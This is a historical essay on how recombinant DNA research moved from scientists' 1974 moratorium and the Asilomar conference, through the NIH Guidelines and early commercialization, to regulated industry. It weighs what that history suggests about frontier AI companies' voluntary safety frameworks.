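# What biotechnology's commercialization suggests about self-governance by frontier AI developers

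## How genetic engineering went from moratorium to regulated industry

Genetic engineering began in university laboratories in the early 1970s, and for its first few years the biologists who did the work also set its safety rules. In 1974 they suspended some of their own experiments. By 1986 genetic engineering was an industry, several US agencies oversaw its products, and the scientists' advisory committee was losing influence.

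People who study artificial intelligence have taken an interest in this history because AI companies also write many of their own safety rules. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety frameworks. These policies require safeguards, and sometimes a halt, depending on what a company's models can do. The biologists' pause and the AI companies' frameworks are both forms of self-governance, meaning rules that the people or firms doing the work set for themselves without being legally required to.

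### The technique and the fear

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a living cell will copy it. The method dates from 1972 and starts with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome. An enzyme cuts the loop open, and the same kind of enzyme cuts up DNA from a second organism, such as a fly, a frog or a human. When a biologist mixes the two in a test tube, some of the pieces join. The biologist then puts the altered loop into a bacterium, and each time the bacterium divides, both daughter cells get a copy. The altered cell is still almost entirely bacterial. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 paper by Talbot, explains that the foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less in a cell that already has thousands. Talbot was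 an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research.

Biologists mostly worked with *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1971 a molecular biologist proposed joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to an *E. coli* plasmid. SV40 causes cancer in mice and hamsters and makes human cells grow abnormally in culture, according to the National Academies' *Safety Regulations*, and some scientists feared that the modified bacterium could settle in someone's intestine and cause a tumor.

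The evidence on SV40 was mixed even then. Singer (1977) wrote in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that millions of people had accidentally received the virus in contaminated polio vaccine in the 1950s, with no sign of harm so far. But nobody had put its genes into a gut bacterium before. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that Paul Berg's group at Stanford built a molecule combining SV40 and *E. coli* DNA in 1972. Berg decided not to insert it into bacteria after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns about that step.

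### From one scientist's doubts to a moratorium

Berg's decision concerned one laboratory, but in June 1973 the whole field took up the question at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer described methods there that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms, and most of those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's two chairs, the biochemist Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll of Yale, drafted the letter and made it public. Singer and Söll (1973) warned that some of the new hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" and asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if it saw the need.

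The Academy set up the committee with Berg in the chair. Its answer appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974 and became known as the Berg letter. Its eleven signers included Boyer, his collaborator Stanley Cohen, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

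- Type 1: building new plasmids that might carry genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into bacteria that lacked them, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature.
- Type 2: linking DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside a cell, such as a plasmid.

They did not ask anyone to stop splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, only to weigh such plans carefully.

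This was a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work. The signers wanted it to last until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading, but they could not enforce it. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that waiting would delay or even prevent some worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science.

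The committee also made two requests that had longer-lasting effects than the pause. It asked the director of NIH to appoint an advisory committee to assess the hazards and devise guidelines for researchers, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. NIH established the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) on 7 October 1974.

### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar Conference Center in California on 24–27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. Attendance was by invitation, and the organizers wanted people doing or planning the research, and experts who could help judge its dangers. One session dealt with ethics and law, but the organizers kept biological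 weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, as Grace notes.

At the end of the third day, the organizers drafted a statement. On the last day, the participants debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions, ending a pause of about seven months. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the statement. Watson and Cohen had both signed the Berg letter, but Watson had since turned firmly against it.

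*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle behind the precautions, which was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because the estimates were mostly guesswork, it proposed starting with strict containment and adjusting as evidence came in. Three kinds of experiments stayed off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten liters if the recombinant DNA could make something harmful.

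The organizers paid little attention to commerce. They observed that the technique had no practical application yet, but they expected it to have some and warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. The participants also agreed to share safer bacterial strains with any interested researcher as they developed them.

### The NIH Guidelines of 1976

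The RAC first met the day after Asilomar. It considered three versions of the guidelines and adopted one in December 1975. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, then dismayed the committee's chairman by insisting on a public hearing, which took place in February 1976. NIH issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, as NIH (1976) noted in announcing them.

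Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by that summer the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". Few people were better placed to know, but the remark deserves some caution. He was defending a decision to issue the guidelines before NIH had completed an environmental impact statement, and the weakening of the agreements was a good reason to hurry.

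The guidelines relied on containment, of two kinds. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory, and it came in four levels:

- P1 was the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 required a laboratory with an inward flow of air, so that the whole room worked like a giant hood.
- P4 confined every experiment to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through glove ports.

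Biological containment meant working with organisms that would not live long if they escaped the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human bowel. EK2 required researchers to weaken K-12 or its plasmids further, for example by making the bacterium sensitive to bile or dependent on nutrients scarce in nature, and to show in laboratory tests that the changes worked. EK3 required tests in animals as well.

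Every experiment with *E. coli* needed both a physical (P) and a biological (EK) containment level. In a "shotgun" experiment, a biologist breaks up all of an organism's DNA and clones the mixture without knowing what each fragment does. Shotgun experiments with bird DNA required P3 and EK2, while those with most plant DNA required only P2 and EK1. If the biologist first purified a single bird fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes, one of the two levels could drop by a step. Primate DNA had the strictest requirement, either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, because it might contain viruses or genes that affect people. No one had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, Singer reported, so the rule effectively banned this work outside the few P4 laboratories.

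NIH also prohibited work with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, work with genes for highly potent toxins, and any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment. It kept Asilomar's ten-liter limit for recombinant DNA with known harmful products, though the RAC could make exceptions for experiments of direct benefit to society.

The scientist in charge of a project was mainly responsible for estimating its hazards, training the staff and reporting accidents. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committee, to inspect equipment and certify that facilities met the required level. At first these committees had little say over the experiments themselves. Fredrickson recalls that American scientists did not want colleagues at their own institutions second-guessing their protocols and preferred decisions from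 NIH. From December 1978, each committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

The RAC advised the NIH director, who made the decisions. The committee drafted and revised the guidelines, and it evaluated weakened strains before the director certified them as EK2 or EK3. It could also take up disputes that NIH's grant reviewers had failed to settle with an applicant. Its original 14 members were all scientists. In 1976, at the committee's suggestion, NIH added a professor of government and a bioethicist. NIH's 1978 revision of the guidelines enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

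The guidelines were not law, but NIH required institutions to follow them as a condition of its funding, and other federal agencies soon did the same with their own grantees. A company that paid for its own research was free to ignore them, though Johnson (1982) reported to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most companies had decided to comply. Members of Congress introduced a dozen or more bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but none reached the floor of either house.

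A few states and towns did legislate. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

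### The industry arrives

In April 1976, before the guidelines came out, Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech, the first company built on the technique. Boyer had signed the Berg letter less than two years earlier. Universities also saw the commercial possibilities. Shortly after the guidelines came out, Stanford asked for a review of government policy on patenting recombinant DNA inventions, which led to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). In 1978 scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope medical center in California produced human insulin in bacteria, which gave the industry its first plausible drug.

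Ownership became much clearer in 1980. On 16 June the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a living organism made in the laboratory. In December Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they made with federal money. Meanwhile, NIH was relaxing its guidelines in steps, starting with a revision in December 1978.

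In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight of biotechnology products among existing agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration would handle drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture crops and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and certain microbes. Unlike the RAC, these agencies had legal power over private firms.

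People disagree about why genetic engineering took this path and whether its history applies to AI. One interpretation is that commerce ended self-governance, because scientists could restrain themselves while they were competing for discoveries but not once patents and company shares were at stake. A more favorable interpretation is that oversight shrank because the risks proved small, and that commercial investment grew at the same time by coincidence. Others argue that this was regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Some doubt that the comparison can guide us at all because AI is too different. Recombinant DNA came out of government-funded university laboratories, whereas companies lead AI development and fund it themselves.

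## The case that commercial stakes ended scientists' self-governance

The historian Susan Wright argued that money and power did more than evidence to end the controls on genetic engineering. Her *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (published online in 2016) traced the rise and fall of those controls in the United States and Britain. She concluded that a broad set of social interests had settled the dispute while the technical problems remained unresolved. Those interests were national governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public. Her book *Molecular Politics* (1994) dated the field's commercialization in stages, from "visions of a commercial future" in 1974–1976 to a "cloning gold rush" in 1979–1982.

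Others have made related arguments. Martin Kenney's 1986 book, *Biotechnology: The University-Industrial Complex*, described how the new field was binding universities to companies. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University studied scientists' financial interests and was himself a member of the RAC, according to Science for the People's critical 1980 account, *Recombinant DNA*. Matthew Cobb, who has a doctorate in psychology and genetics, has written a history of genetic engineering. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), he argued that societies need to debate a technology before it is commercialized.

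Put together, their arguments suggest a chain of four steps:

1. A laboratory technique acquires market value.
2. The scientists who know it best acquire patents, shares or positions in companies.
3. Openness starts to cost them something, so they share less.
4. The government still needs experts to judge the risks, and those experts now have a stake in the answer.

Self-governance depends on other people taking scientists' word about the risks of their work. People have less reason to take a biologist's word when the biologist owns shares in a company, even if the biologist sincerely believes that the risks are small, and even if that belief is right.

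### A patent application during the moratorium

Gene cloning attracted commercial interest early. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reconstructs the story from letters and interviews. By October 1973, John Morrow, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory, had put frog DNA into bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. The bacteria copied the DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step toward making a protein, which suggested that bacteria might one day manufacture animal hormones. *The New York Times* reported the experiment in May 1974, mentioning insulin for diabetics but not hazards. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and set out to get a patent.

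The patent and the moratorium then advanced side by side:

- 24 June 1974: Cohen submits a description of the invention to Stanford's licensing office.
- 26 July 1974: *Science* publishes the Berg letter, with Cohen and Boyer among the signers.
- November 1974: Stanford applies for the patent.
- February 1975: the Asilomar conference ends the moratorium.
- 31 March 1975: the patent office, in an initial decision, accepts most of the claims on the process.
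- April 1976: Boyer co-founds Genentech.

One of these dates has an innocent explanation. US law gave inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, and Cohen and Boyer had published their first paper in November 1973. Stanford therefore had to file by November 1974 or lose its claim, regardless of the moratorium. The two scientists were also not eager businessmen at first. Cohen hesitated until Reimers argued that universities should not leave the profits from basic research to private industry, and in January 1975 Cohen told Stanford's patent attorney that he would not gain personally.

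Still, the patent caused trouble before it had earned any money. The attorney asked Morrow and Robert Helling, who had each written papers with Cohen and Boyer, to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. Both refused. Morrow wanted to know how anyone could patent work that NIH had mostly paid for. On 10 February 1975, two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers told a Stanford administrator that other scientists might wonder about the university's motives in filing a patent while telling them to "go slow". People at a meeting in Berg's office considered giving the invention away or abandoning the patent, but Stanford kept it.

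Few participants at Asilomar knew about any of this. Helling asked Cohen about the patent application during the conference, and Cohen refused to discuss it. A *Rolling Stone* reporter described one man there as hiding like a newly arrested mobster, and Cohen later admitted he was that man. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out before or during the meeting, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quick. Berg seems to have shared this worry. According to Cobb, he was "horrified" to learn of the patent a few weeks before the meeting, although in Yi's account Reimers had already approached Berg about patenting in 1974 and found him reluctant.

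Two of the people who signed the Berg letter had an undisclosed commercial interest in the technique when their colleagues met to write rules for it. It is much harder to show that this interest changed the rules. Cohen voted against the Asilomar statement, as did James Watson, who had no share in the patent. The statement passed anyway, and the NIH Guidelines that followed were stricter than the statement. If commercial stakes had already ended self-governance by February 1975, one would expect Cohen's side to have won and the rules to have been weaker.

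Cohen presented the patent as a safety measure. When other scientists accused him at a June 1976 symposium of trying to control DNA cloning research, he answered that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH Guidelines to get a license. The idea had merit because the guidelines did not otherwise bind privately funded research. But Reimers had conceded in 1974 that the main protection against misuse was scientists' responsible conduct, and Yi finds little evidence that patenting did much to regulate the technique in the years of intense competition that followed.

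The patent history also supports the commercial reading, because it shows that a scientist who held back could lose credit for an invention. In 1972 Janet Mertz, another of Berg's graduate students, discovered with Ronald Davis that a particular enzyme leaves cut DNA with sticky ends, which makes it easy to join any two pieces. She used the method to build molecules of SV40 and plasmid DNA that could in theory have multiplied in *E. coli*, then sterilized them because of the possible hazard. Cohen and Boyer went ahead with safer material, using the same joining method, and became the only legal inventors, although Helling thought that Mertz, Davis and Morrow all belonged on any list of inventors.

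### How many scientists had a stake

Very few scientists had a direct financial interest in gene splicing in 1974. That changed after Genentech was founded. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* recounts how molecular geneticists and venture capitalists founded Biogen two years later, and how drug companies began paying for work in academic laboratories. By 1984 nearly half of all biotechnology companies were funding university research, although the government remained its main funder. Stuart and Ding (2006), in *When Do Scientists Become Entrepreneurs?*, traced how having colleagues in commerce drew university life scientists into founding biotechnology firms or joining their scientific advisory boards.

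In a study published in 1996, Krimsky and his colleagues tried to measure how common such interests had become. They checked whether the first or last author of articles in 14 journals was an academic with a financial interest in the research described. In biology, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually runs the laboratory. The Scientist's *Studies Call Attention To Ethics Of Industry Support* reported that 34% of the articles had a first or last author with such an interest, and that virtually none mentioned it.

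That striking figure counts articles rather than scientists, so a prolific author with shares in a company can appear several times. It comes from two decades after Asilomar and does not single out the people who advised on the safety of recombinant DNA. It also does not measure whether the money affected anyone's judgment. Scientific American's *The Ties That Bind* raised a similar objection, that without proof of wrongdoing these are largely arguments about perception. *Nature* went further and warned against "financial correctness" in an editorial responding to the study.

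This objection is weaker than it looks, because perception matters a good deal when a profession asks the public to let it regulate itself. Krimsky's own remedy was fairly mild. He told Tufts Journal in *Science for sale* that everyone has the right to make money but that scientists must disclose a financial interest when they write about their work.

Some evidence suggests that industry money also made scientists less open. Powledge's *Student-Faculty Ties Examined* describes a 1985 survey of almost 700 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in fields related to biotechnology. A little over a third had industry support, either directly or through a professor. At least 12% felt constrained in discussing their work, though a majority thought the benefits of industry money outweighed the risks.

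Biologists kept secrets before they had anything to sell. When Cohen and Boyer got their method to work in March 1973, Cohen wanted to say nothing until the paper came out, but Boyer disclosed it in a talk at the Gordon conference that June. Reimers did not become interested in patenting it for almost another year. Competition to publish first was enough to make Cohen cautious, and patents later added a second reason for secrecy.

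### The race to clone insulin

The work on insulin is the best evidence for the claim that commerce made scientists careless about their own rules. At least three groups were pursuing the gene: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, Howard Goodman's at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Boyer's, also at UCSF, which worked with Genentech. Whoever got bacteria to make human insulin would have a famous result and a drug to sell.

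Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's laboratory, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid called pBR322, obtained from Boyer's laboratory. He believed pBR322 had been approved and did not know that NIH had yet to certify it. That was an easy mistake to make under new and complicated rules. The UCSF scientists' later conduct is harder to excuse, because they kept working with the clones after discovering the breach on 4 February and went on to show that one of them contained insulin sequences. They eventually destroyed the clones.

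The public learned of the breach because reporters heard a rumor that a California laboratory had broken the rules. The university investigated, and *Science* published the story later in 1977. By then the group had published its own paper in the same journal, describing the experiment with a different plasmid, pMB9. According to Yi, some people suspected that the group had not really done the work with pMB9, since it finished only three weeks after NIH certified that plasmid.

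David Martin, a microbiologist at UCSF, complained that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab has tainted interpersonal relations". Janet Hopson, a writer who spent 95 days observing Boyer's laboratory there, found the young scientists intensely competitive and wrote that it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

It is hard to tell how much of this was about money. The people racing for insulin also wanted the credit, and earlier biologists had raced just as hard for discoveries that nobody could sell. But the episode shows that self-governance was already weak in a university laboratory that was obliged to follow the guidelines. The scientists knew about the problem without anyone outside the laboratory having to find it, and they still carried on for weeks.

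Genentech, the competitor with the most obvious commercial motive, responded very differently to the same rules. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one, so in February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at the City of Hope medical center to build an insulin gene from chemicals. A synthetic gene lacked the unknown fragments that made natural animal DNA worrying. The team tested the approach on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, in 1977 and produced human insulin in 1978. Riggs later recalled that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

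Genentech's method avoided the hazard that the regulation was for, though one can call the choice evasion, since the company made it partly to avoid regulation. Genentech also won the race. Gilbert's group had to take its work to a P4 laboratory in Britain after the controversy in Cambridge, and the allegations against Goodman's group raised doubts about whether that group could patent its clones.

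### Money arrived as fear was fading

NIH began relaxing its guidelines in December 1978, three months after Genentech announced its insulin. Wright's account gives reason to look for industry's influence on this change, and industry did have access to federal health officials. Wright's sources include minutes of a meeting between those officials and the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association on 13 October 1978.

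But the same records include a summary of a meeting between NIH's director and private industry on 2 June 1976, and NIH issued its strict original guidelines three weeks later. Industry's access to NIH therefore cannot explain both results. Several things had changed in between, which makes it hard to isolate the cause. Genetic engineering had become a business. Laboratory tests of the risks had been reassuring. Biologists had also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms and that bacteria cannot edit out, so a stray animal gene was less likely to do anything in *E. coli*.

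The order of events does not settle whether commercial stakes ended self-governance. *The Biology Business*, a 1982 commentary, describes the safety controversy as fading in 1979 and a new one, about commerce, as starting in 1980. If so, much of the fear had subsided before most of the money came. But expected money can influence people before it arrives, and Stanford's patent application and Genentech both predated the guidelines. According to *Biotechnology and the transformation of vaccine innovation*, NIH had been loosening its patent rules since the late 1960s, so the push to commercialize publicly funded research began before both gene splicing and the moratorium.

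Wright's strongest reply is that much scientific uncertainty remained when the controls were lifted. When evidence leaves a question partly open, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. This is a good argument against the view that the data alone settled the policy. It does not show that commercial interests were decisive, because scientists had other reasons to want the rules lifted. Berg, who had been reluctant to patent academic work, was badly frustrated by the political fight his warning had started, as Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes. Scientists who did experiments under the guidelines also had an interest in loosening them, whether or not they owned shares. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss told NIH in 1976 that the public might see researchers as having a vested interest simply because they did this kind of work.

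Comparing the United States with Britain does not help much either, because both countries had access to the same evidence and hoped for a biotechnology industry. A better test would compare experts who had seen the same data to see whether those with company ties judged the risks to be smaller. Krimsky's count could not do this because it recorded what authors owned, not what they thought about hazards.

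The commercial reading is therefore right that scientists had real commercial stakes, which arrived early and often went undisclosed. Its explanation of why the rules were relaxed is weaker. Those stakes probably sped up the change and gave the public better reasons to distrust it, but the history does not show that NIH would have kept strict rules if scientists had had no commercial stakes.

### A closed meeting, with or without the money

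In *Taking responsibility*, the historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) makes a different criticism of Asilomar, one that does not depend on commercial stakes. He argues that the conference's real legacy is a model in which scientists take responsibility for governing themselves and expect public trust in return. He writes that this may protect their autonomy and keep the public quiet in the short run, but that in the long run it has produced distrust.

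The planning of the conference is some evidence for his view. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had been active in debates about the social effects of genetic engineering. When one of them asked Signer about the risks of certain hybrid organisms, he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research. The organizers did not invite him. Signer belonged to a group that thought scientists alone should not decide who would benefit from the technology and who would bear its risks.

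The difference affects the choice of remedy. Under Krimsky's disclosure rule, participants at Asilomar would have learned of Cohen's patent, but the rule would not have opened the meeting to anyone else. A panel of scientists with no investments could still define the question too narrowly. Critics at the time often made both complaints together. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, protesters carried a sign that read "public debate before private profit".

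The two problems also made each other worse. The organizers had limited most of the discussion to technical hazards, so there was no natural moment to ask who would own the technique. One participant later regretted that Asilomar had done little or nothing about the effects of "big-business-driven biotechnology" on universities and society.

### From biologists to AI companies

Cobb applies the commercial argument to AI. He writes that once large financial interests are involved, it is already too late to do much to restrict a technology's development, and that AI has reached that point. Biotechnology is a weak precedent for so strong a claim, because the NIH Guidelines came out after the patent application and the founding of Genentech. Cobb could fairly answer that the financial interests were not yet large, since Genentech's early venture funding for the insulin project was $100,000. But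 federal agencies took on oversight of the industry in 1986, when the interests were much larger.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that called for slower AI development and several new checks on companies. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. He notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he expects Amodei to revise the proposals if they ever get in Anthropic's way.

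Karpf's best point is his question about who would pay embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. If they earn as much as the company's engineers, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job there. The last step of the biotechnology argument applies here too, because the people who understand the risk well enough to judge it are the people the industry wants to hire. Karpf takes his own precedents from finance, arguing that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it, whereas the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed as a check on Enron.

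In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answers this kind of criticism by arguing that competition can also reward safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also acknowledges a tension in his strategy, because a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices but also speeds up the whole field.

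The mechanism is plausible. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) notes that Alphabet and Microsoft have both warned investors that products seen as unethical could hurt them financially. But the main evidence for the race to the top is Amodei's account of his own company's recruiting. Recruits can reward only the practices they can see, and Green cites an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley which found that showing how seriously a company took ethics counted for more than real changes to its products. This kind of competition does little to encourage safety practices that are expensive and invisible from outside.

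Rules sometimes helped align safety with profit in biotechnology. Genentech built a synthetic gene because the guidelines made the natural one so hard to use. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation in Greater Boston, including the rules that came out of the fight in Cambridge, enabled the biotechnology industry there rather than holding it back. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Those companies competed under requirements they could not drop when a rival got ahead, as they could in a voluntary race to the top.

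## The case that oversight shrank because the risks proved small

In January 1979 Paul Berg wrote to Senator Harrison Schmitt to oppose any law on recombinant DNA research. Less than five years earlier, in a 1974 letter, he had asked the world's biologists to halt some of their experiments. Berg (1979) told Schmitt that the data, discussions and experience of the past four years had removed his early concerns. He denied that the signers of the 1974 letter had been convinced of imminent disaster. He said they had wanted people to examine the question before the research went ahead at full speed.

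Many of those closest to the events say self-governance worked. In their account, biologists paused when they did not know the risks, accepted strict rules while they were still guessing, and relaxed the rules as they learned more. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, makes this case in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that Asilomar and the RAC set research back by two or three years at most, and he thinks the caution was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975. He suggests that the rules were, if anything, slow to change. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, worried that the RAC was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

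Fredrickson, who ran NIH throughout, conceded in 1979 that people might one day see the affair as a "social aberration", but he still thought scientists should respond to the next uncertain risk in the same way. Later writers have been more generous. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, credit the people who wrote the guidelines with four decades of successful self-regulation. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, write that the debate led to clear measures that make the technique safe to use. Neither is inclined to defend the field, since Pollack raised the original objection to Berg's experiment and Cobb wants public debate to come before commerce.

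### What the Falmouth meeting settled

The molecular biologists who wrote the 1976 guidelines knew much more about DNA than about disease. Fredrickson admitted that they had especially lacked advice from infection experts, who had a better sense of how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. A workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, took up that question in June 1977.

To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium must survive the stomach, settle in the bowel despite competition from the bacteria already there, make its host ill and reach the next person. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and no longer settled in the bowel, and one added gene was unlikely to supply everything it lacked. Researchers had already tried to make K-12 dangerous by using older methods to add genes known to help bacteria cause disease, but they had not produced a fully pathogenic strain. According to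 Talbot, the experts at Falmouth agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

Animal tests of χ1776, a weakened form of K-12, also suggested that the risks were small. Researchers tried to establish it in rats and mice raised without any bacteria. Such animals should be easy to colonize because χ1776 would have no competitors, but every attempt failed.

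The conclusion reached at Falmouth was convincing, but it covered only epidemics caused by K-12. A bacterium that dies in the gut within days might first pass its new genes to a hardier one. Later NIH-funded tests found that supposedly disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than expected, and that *E. coli* lasted longer than expected in sewage plants and on laboratory benches. By the end of 1979, nobody had properly tested whether the genes could pass to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. At least one RAC member thought these results were a reason to keep the rules unchanged.

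### The polyoma experiments

The Falmouth workshop mostly pooled what people already knew. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of a tumor virus into a gut bacterium and seeing whether it harmed an animal.

Rowe and Martin chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumors in newborn hamsters. It infects mice easily, and infected mice make antibodies, so a blood test can reveal even a slight infection. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12, then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or by injection. If the viral DNA escaped from the bacteria into a mouse's cells and started making virus, antibodies would appear.

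The experiment was slow to get under way. Fredrickson observes in his memoir that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar made it harder to find out what the risks were. In May 1977, opponents sued to stop the experiment. Federal judge Smith refused to block it in *Mack v. Califano* (1978), finding that NIH had considered the risks carefully and that an injunction would delay important information. The work went ahead at Fort Detrick, Maryland, once the center of the army's biological weapons research.

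In 1979 the researchers reported that the live bacteria had not infected the mice. The viral DNA could still infect mice when the researchers cut it free and injected it. The virus therefore seemed unable to spread from the bacterium, which was good evidence against the particular accident that people had feared since 1971.

But an infection test can miss a cancer risk. *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979) reported that polyoma DNA cut in a certain region caused more tumors in suckling hamsters than intact DNA did. *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment representing the 5' half of the early gene region is oncogenic* reported tumors in newborn hamsters from a piece of the virus copied in a plasmid. A piece of the virus cannot make new virus, so a mouse exposed to it would test negative on Rowe and Martin's blood test. The hamster experiments used purified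 DNA on newborn animals, which is very different from a bacterium in a laboratory worker's gut, so they did not show that anyone was in danger.

The choice of test is also open to criticism. Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes a planning meeting transcript that Susan Wright studied. One scientist said that using known pathogens made more sense scientifically but would be going "politically in the wrong direction". Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and added that both mattered because so much science was at stake. According to Grist, the weakened bacteria did give some test animals tumors, but NIH told a 1979 press conference that the research was "perfectly safe", and the disturbing results never reached a major journal.

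The charge of suppression seems too strong, because the paper on cut polyoma DNA appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that August. The transcript is harder to dismiss, because it shows that at least some of the scientists preferred an experiment that would reassure the public to one they thought would teach them more. That preference does not make the mouse results wrong, and polyoma was a sensitive test of a fear that many people held.

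### Four years of loosening

The first revision of the guidelines took almost two years. The RAC began work on it in January 1977, and in July 1978 NIH published a proposal that filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*. NIH mailed the proposal to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. That December, NIH issued the revised guidelines, which generally lowered the containment levels and exempted the experiments that NIH considered least hazardous.

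It also made later changes much easier. Anyone could propose one. NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, and the committee would discuss it in public and vote on what to recommend. After that, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months. Johnson and Talbot describe the main steps:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | The December 1978 revision takes effect, with lower containment and the first exemptions. |
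| January 1980 | Physical containment falls for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. Many scientists using it now notify only their local biosafety committee, not NIH. |
| November 1980 | Containment falls again, including for additional host cells, and notification rules change further. |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts becomes exempt. |
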